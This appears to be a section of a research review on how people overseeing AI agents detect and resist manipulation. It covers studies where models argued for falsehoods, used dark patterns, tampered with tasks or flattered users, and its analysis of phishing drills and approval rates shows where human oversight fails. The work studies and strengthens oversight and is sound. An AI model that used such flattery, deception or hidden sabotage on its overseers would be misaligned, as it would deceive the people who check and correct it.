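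Confidence helped only when it was justified. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that people who were 50% confident in an answer were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. When people were 90% confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. An employee who knows her company's systems well therefore has some protection against false claims about them, but little against false claims about a customer's systems she has never seen.

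Some of the AI's influence came from the conversation itself. Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that gave the AI's answer without reasons. Across all conditions, the hint changed 17% of final answers and the conversation changed 42%. In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with an AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with a human one in 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with the AI's success, even when the researchers looked only at its opening message. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may also have been responding to people who already seemed friendly.

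### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether people reported noticing manipulation and whether they resisted it, since either can happen without the other. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a week in Paris and to research a presentation about social media with the help of GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, they made the model use a "dark pattern", a way of steering people against their interests. For example, it might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of bread, or bring up a topic the user hadn't asked about. After each point, participants made a choice that showed whether they had followed the AI's lead.

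Unlike DeepMind's participants, these people could check some of what the AI told them. At one point it praised one hotel and described another in a single flat sentence. Both hotels were real, with links to their Google listings, and the one it praised had worse ratings and a higher price.

A button for reporting dark patterns stayed on the screen throughout, which hinted to everyone that some messages might contain them, but 80% of participants never reported a scripted dark pattern. Participants with no other help followed the AI's lead 71.7% of the time. For another group, a cartoon dog barked and showed a dismissible warning whenever a second AI model detected a dark pattern. This group followed the AI's lead 53.7% of the time, but its members did not report more dark patterns or say afterwards that they had been more aware of them.

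People may have noticed more than they reported with the button, because reporting a message takes effort and there is little point in reporting one that the dog has just barked at. But the groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked about awareness after the task. The warnings may have worked by making people pause over a suggestion without leading them to see it as manipulative.

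Two other groups read a description of the dark patterns before they started, and a third had to write a reply to each of the dog's warnings before continuing. None of the three differed significantly from the group without help, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group that had to reply followed the AI 63.0% of the time, not significantly different from the 53.7% in the group that could dismiss the warnings.

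The figure of 71.7% does not measure the effect of the dark patterns. If the AI compliments a user's taste and then suggests a museum, the user may accept because she likes museums. To find out what the compliment added, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same suggestion without it. The warnings might also have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion. The conversations included choices made while the AI was behaving normally, and these could show whether people became more cautious there too.

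Students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment got no feedback. Those who had talked to an AI that was always wrong rated it as mistaken more often than students with a reliable one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two AIs persuaded students about equally often in the last conversation (89% and 90% of the time). The students with the unreliable AI had some sense that it was unreliable but did not act on it.

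Participants were also poor judges of why an AI was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students whose adviser had misled them four times thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to argue for wrong answers. Most people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agents called them helpful, including about 87% of those who talked to the simpler version in financial scenarios. In the same scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the version with a list of techniques mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with none of those who talked to the neutral version.

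A researcher who only asks overseers whether they noticed anything suspicious may therefore misjudge how many gave in. Warnings like the dog's would look useless by that measure, though they seem to have changed people's choices. A training course could do the opposite, making employees better at describing manipulation without reducing the number of dangerous requests they approve.

### Language models in place of participants

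Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot show people some messages. Some researchers therefore have one language model play the participant while another tries to manipulate it. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their policy studies. They gave each simulated participant a personality with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to the AI's suggestions, and had it discuss the policy with Gemini.

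Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated people than with real ones. When it had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its messages to simulated people contained a cue, compared with 30.3% of its messages to real people. When it had only a hidden goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulation more than doubled both rates, so it would have been a poor guide to how often real people encounter manipulation. It was much better for comparing the two sets of instructions, because explicit instructions to manipulate raised the rate by a similar factor in both groups (2.9 with simulated people and 3.4 with real ones).

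Akbulut and colleagues think the rates were higher because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. For example, Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt more often because half of the personalities were instructed to resist. The researchers also note that they could prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person would read its messages. If they did, part of the gap would be due to their prompts.

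Unlike the human studies, the simulations included a comparison in which Gemini had no side to promote and only helped the simulated person decide. In that comparison, 1.9% of its messages contained a cue. When Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate anyone, 22.3% did.

These conversations can show what tactics an AI will try, but not whether those tactics would work on a person. The instructions for one of the simulated personalities included "you have a tendency to accept its advice". If that simulated person gives in, the researchers have only confirmed that it followed their instructions. A language model also has no bonus to lose and doesn't get tired, and its training data may include a description of the experiment it is taking part in.

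Leaving the level of resistance out of the instructions would avoid the first problem, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against people. The evidence so far is discouraging, since none of the models that stood in for people in the warden study predicted their behaviour consistently well. Matching people's average behaviour would not be enough, because a simulation can do that and still respond differently when the situation changes, as Geller's detached actors did. A convincing test would have the simulation predict the effect of a new condition, such as a second approver or a larger bonus, before researchers try it on people. The simulation should also reproduce how much people differ, because one in which everyone is moderately gullible could miss a few people who approve everything.

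### Why present models set no ceiling

The experiments in this section used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and several OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Stronger models had replaced all of them by the end of 2026. When one of these models failed to change what people did, as when Gemini did not change payments for supplements, it was following particular instructions in a short conversation. A better persuader might have succeeded with the same people.

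Some of the failures were clearly due to the model. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first three experiments, sometimes conceded that the participant was right. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubled in size every day, it did so in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend the wrong answer. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often, but even on the remaining ones GPT-4.5 had abandoned 4.6% of its false positions. If a participant kept her correct answer because GPT-4.5 conceded, that doesn't show she could resist a more persistent model.

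Researchers also limited what the models could do. A participant in the first of these experiments talked to the AI for a little over a minute on average, while an AI agent at work might have months to learn what its overseer responds to. The experiments used only text, and for ethical reasons the models could not threaten anyone with real harm. Developers had trained the models to be helpful assistants, not specifically to get dangerous requests approved.

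The rate at which people give in to one model is not an upper limit for a stronger model, although the stronger model will not necessarily manipulate people more successfully. It might be better at refusing instructions to deceive, or people might trust it less if they knew how persuasive it was. Suppose that a company tests 200 employees against the best model available and none of them approves a dangerous request. The company can be fairly confident that fewer than about 2% of similar employees would give in to the same model under the same conditions, but the test provides no such limit for the model that replaces it.

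## People checking an AI agent in a simulated job

An AI agent can do something harmful without persuading its overseer of anything, if the overseer doesn't notice. Researchers study this by giving participants an invented job and an agent to help with it, then having the agent work against them. A participant who fails to stop the harm has missed a warning or approved something by mistake, whereas a gatekeeper who releases the AI in the AI-box game does so knowingly.

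### Nine jobs with a compromised assistant

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 paid online participants three short jobs each from a set of nine. The jobs included choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs, writing a patient's medical report, answering emails and comparing ways to travel. Participants received a role, an objective, realistic documents and an agent running on GPT-4o, all on a platform called HAT-Lab. The researchers had tampered with the agent in every job. For example, it might put the wrong candidate first or overstate one company's fare by $10.

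A tutorial encouraged participants to work naturally and focus on the task. The researchers did not say they were studying deception, but everyone received some warning about the agent. One group saw a single notice at the start, and another saw a reminder beside every answer. A third group had to acknowledge a pop-up before going on when the agent produced something suspicious.

After finishing all three jobs, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. With the single notice, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% described it correctly. The share who noticed was 20% with the reminders and 25% with the pop-ups.

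The abstract says that "only 8.6% of participants" noticed an attack, but the figure is almost certainly a share of jobs. The paper gives the size of the single-notice group as 101 in one place and 183 in another, and no whole number of people out of either total rounds to 8.6%. Each person did three jobs, however, and 26 of 303 jobs or 47 of 549 would both fit. Another table lists 85 of all 303 participants (28%) as having noticed at least one attack, though people still missed most of the attacks.

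Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants. With the single notice, they spotted 6.8% of the problems and everyone else spotted 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", and suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's work but trusted the way the agent had produced it. But if the group sizes in the tables are right, the experts spotted about 14 problems in 207 jobs and the others about 33 in 342, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experts also did slightly worse with the stronger warnings.

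The two groups also did different mixes of jobs, because the researchers gave the software and medicine jobs to people with a relevant background. Problems in those jobs may have been harder to see. So the study is only weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing a compromised agent, though it gives no sign that expertise protects them.

### Told to finish the task

The tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their task, which probably lowered the rate at which they noticed problems. One participant explained missing the alerts by saying "I was more focused on solving problems". Nobody earned more for catching an error, either. But the result was not inevitable, since people who got stronger warnings noticed two to three times as many problems.

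Whether this is a flaw depends on whom the participants represent. The instructions are realistic for someone who uses an agent to get through her own work, since she also wants to finish and her employer may never have asked her to look for sabotage. They are much less realistic for an employee whose job is to check the agent. To find out how much the instructions matter, a researcher could tell a random half of the participants to complete the job and tell the other half that they will be held responsible for any mistake the agent makes.

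Some problems may also have been almost impossible to notice. A fare that is $10 too high looks like any other fare, so a participant would need a reason to doubt it and somewhere to check it. If she had neither, missing the error would not show whether she was paying attention. The study's results fit this explanation, because the pop-ups helped a great deal in jobs where checking was easy, such as reading through a letter, and much less with travel plans and email.

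Li and colleagues do not describe any participants who did the same jobs with an untampered agent. GPT-4o makes ordinary mistakes, and a cautious person might answer "unsure" about good work. If participants with a sound agent had found something questionable in 6% of jobs, the tampering would explain less than a third of the 8.6%. This comparison is even more important for the pop-up group. Someone who has just dismissed an alert about suspicious output may answer "yes" because she remembers the alert, without having seen anything wrong herself.

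The questionnaire may have raised the figures in another way. For each job, it had a question about whether the participant had noticed anything, followed by a description of the problem and a question about how serious it was. Anyone who answered in that order had a strong hint by the time she reached her second job.

The main results also cover only what people said they noticed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment suggested that this can be a poor guide to what people let through.

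### Watching an agent instead of doing the work

If people are poor at checking an agent, they might do better without one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how people did alone and when overseeing an agent. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or an unrequested item in the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

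On average across the 16 sites, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The paper's text says oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's rate by about nine percentage points.

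Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. In earlier tests without a human overseer, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and had stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five. If it did the same in the study, a participant who let it carry on would have avoided those 11 tricks without noticing them. On the five sites where Operator asked, people avoided the trick 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone. Nearly half of these decisions still went wrong, even though the agent had drawn attention to them. An overseer could not count on a manipulative agent to ask at the right moment.

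Participants were also slightly more likely to report no awareness of manipulation when overseeing Operator (66% of cases) than when working alone (59%). Several said they had looked only at the product Operator selected. Participants often avoided a trick by stopping the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is a sensible habit for an overseer, but in the study they lost nothing by stopping. Nobody needed the product, and the personal information on the forms was fictional.

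Tang and colleagues showed participants recordings of Operator rather than a live system. Participants could pause, skip or continue the recordings. Everyone therefore oversaw the same agent, but nobody could question or correct it and see what it did next.

### When checking turns into an argument

A live AI system can respond when people question it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented clothing company and recommend one of its brands for investment. Nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, in many of which the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

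When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 often defended it. It first added statistics and other information that supported its conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. If they continued to question it, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport, even when the recommendation was wrong.

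The extra figures may have been honest persuasion if they were accurate and relevant, but the flattery and reassurance are closer to manipulation. This is good evidence that an overseer can face such tactics even when nobody planned them. In the experiments by Google DeepMind and others, by contrast, researchers gave the model a side to argue for.

The study is less informative about how well the tactics work. Walsh does not report how many consultants ended up with a worse recommendation, or mention a group who checked GPT-4's answers using another source. It is also hard to establish from logs that stronger challenges made GPT-4 defend itself more strongly, because consultants choose when to challenge it and may push hardest on complicated questions that need long answers anyway. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so not all models respond to challenges this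 way.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which seems right whatever the size of the effect. A consultant who asks GPT-4 whether its figures are correct gives it another chance to persuade her, while opening the company's accounts gives her evidence that the model did not write.

### How rare the bad requests are

Experiments on supervision usually contain far more bad requests than a real job does, because researchers would otherwise wait a long time to see one. In one extreme example, a browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Players made 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs and missed about a third of the threats, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which the game's maker wrote.

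Anthropic's testers missed far more (86%), but each saw only one dangerous command and had no warning of it. The players knew they were looking for threats and saw one every few seconds, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest may come from the choice of commands or from the kind of people who seek out a game about catching rogue agents. Some people played more than once, so the 40,000 runs came from fewer than 40,000 players.

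Expecting threats leads people to block safe commands too. Players blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. They caught every threat in 35% of runs, but in only 21% of runs they caught every threat and blocked no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

An invented example shows how the proportion of bad requests in an experiment can mislead. Half of an agent's requests in the experiment are bad. Participants approve 20% of the bad ones and refuse 10% of the safe ones. A company applies the result to an employee who handles 100,000 requests, of which one in a thousand is bad. The table shows what would happen if her error rates matched the participants', and what might happen if she grew less suspicious, refusing only 0.5% of safe requests but approving 70% of bad ones.

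| Per 100,000 requests | Experiment | Job, same error rates | Job, less suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 50,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad requests approved | 10,000 | 20 | 70 |
| Safe requests refused | 5,000 | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 89% | 0.8% | 6% |

The company could overestimate or underestimate how many bad requests its employees will approve. In the experiment, one request in ten led to a wrong approval. If the company expects the same rate at work, it will predict 10,000 wrong approvals when there would be 20 or 70. If it instead assumes that employees will miss 20% of bad requests, as the participants did, its estimate may be too low. An employee with the participants' error rates would be wrong in more than 99% of her refusals, and each mistaken refusal would delay someone's work. She would have good reason to refuse less often, and would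 then miss more bad requests. In the invented numbers, her miss rate rises from 20% to 70%.

The same arithmetic applies to figures from real work. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. They may well do so, but we can't tell from the approval rate whether anybody is reading the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's test with a planted command is better evidence, because the company knew the right answer.

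### Unannounced tests on real staff

Employers have planted false requests among real ones for years. In a phishing drill, a company sends its staff a fake email like those criminals use to steal passwords, and records who clicks on the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed drills run in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The data covered 19,789 employees, who received one fake email a month for eight months. The centre randomly assigned each employee to receive one of four kinds of training after clicking, or to a control group that saw only an error page. It also randomised which of ten messages they received and in what order.

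The click rate depended heavily on the message. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. Rates differed widely even between two messages about staff benefits, as only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling in benefits. Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the study's authors, said in their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

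A single figure for how often people give in to a manipulative AI can mislead, because the rate depends on the message. The staff would have seemed nearly immune to a researcher who used only the password notice, and alarmingly careless to one who used only the vacation policy. An AI agent that can try one message after another can also fool more people than the average for a single message suggests. About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

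More than half the staff (56%) clicked on at least one fake email, so a few gullible people did not account for most of the clicks. If everyone had been equally likely to click, the average rate of about 13% per email would have meant nearly two-thirds clicking at least once. The lower actual figure suggests that some people were more prone to click than others, but hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails clicked on the eighth.

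The drills also offer a rare comparison between role-play and real work. In several earlier laboratory studies, participants role-played handling email, and those trained when they made a mistake became better at spotting phishing. At UC San Diego Health, trained staff clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. One likely reason is that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Laboratory participants have come to take part and will usually read what the researcher gives them, while a nurse between patients may close the page. The role-plays may therefore have shown what people can learn from the training, but not what they would learn at work. Ho and colleagues think the content of the training may also have contributed to the small effect, so the difference between acting and real work is probably not the whole explanation.

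An unannounced test has other advantages over role-play. Staff have no reason to act a part, they did not volunteer for a study of deception, and they receive the false message while busy with other things. They may still suspect a drill. Employees at the medical centre knew it ran drills, but not when the next one would come.

A click is an imperfect measure of failure. Someone might open a link and then refuse to type in her password, and someone who never clicked might not have read the email. Repeated drills are even harder to interpret because, as *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out, the records mix up lasting differences between people with real changes in their behaviour. An employee who clicks in March and again in April may be easily fooled, or April's email may have been more convincing. Training usually goes only to people who have clicked, so a company that compares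 trained with untrained staff is partly comparing people who were less careful to begin with to people who were more careful. The control group at UC San Diego Health avoided this problem.

### Consent and scale

Employees in a drill have not agreed to that particular test and may have no practical way to refuse it. The medical centre told its staff that their results would not affect their employment, but its only explanation afterwards was the training itself. The university's review board decided that the analysis was not research on human subjects, because the drills already existed and the researchers received anonymous data. That decision is easier to defend for one fake email a month than for an agent that spends three weeks befriending an employee and then makes her feel guilty for refusing a request, since the friendship would be hard to undo with an explanation.

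A company could ask its staff once a year to agree to unannounced tests. They would probably be more alert for the first few weeks, so the researcher would have to wait before starting. Those who agreed might also differ from those who declined. But everyone tested would at least have had a choice.

Detecting a small effect also takes many participants. Suppose that 10% of staff fail a test and that a safeguard would reduce this by 1.7 percentage points, as training did at the medical centre. A company that tested each person once would need about 4,500 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. Few companies have 9,000 employees who oversee AI agents. They could test the same people repeatedly, but people who recognise one test will learn to expect another.

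Everyday oversight also lasts longer than any of these experiments. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who, as part of their normal job, spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. HAT-Lab participants finished in about 40 minutes, so they had little time to become discouraged in this way.

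Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work and did not plant any errors for them to find, which would have been difficult. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, or about 480 for all eight over twelve weeks. If one conversation in a thousand were bad, the tutors would probably not have seen any. Planting ten would let the researchers count how many the tutors caught, but about one conversation in 50 would then be bad, and a tutor who had found two or three would start looking for more.
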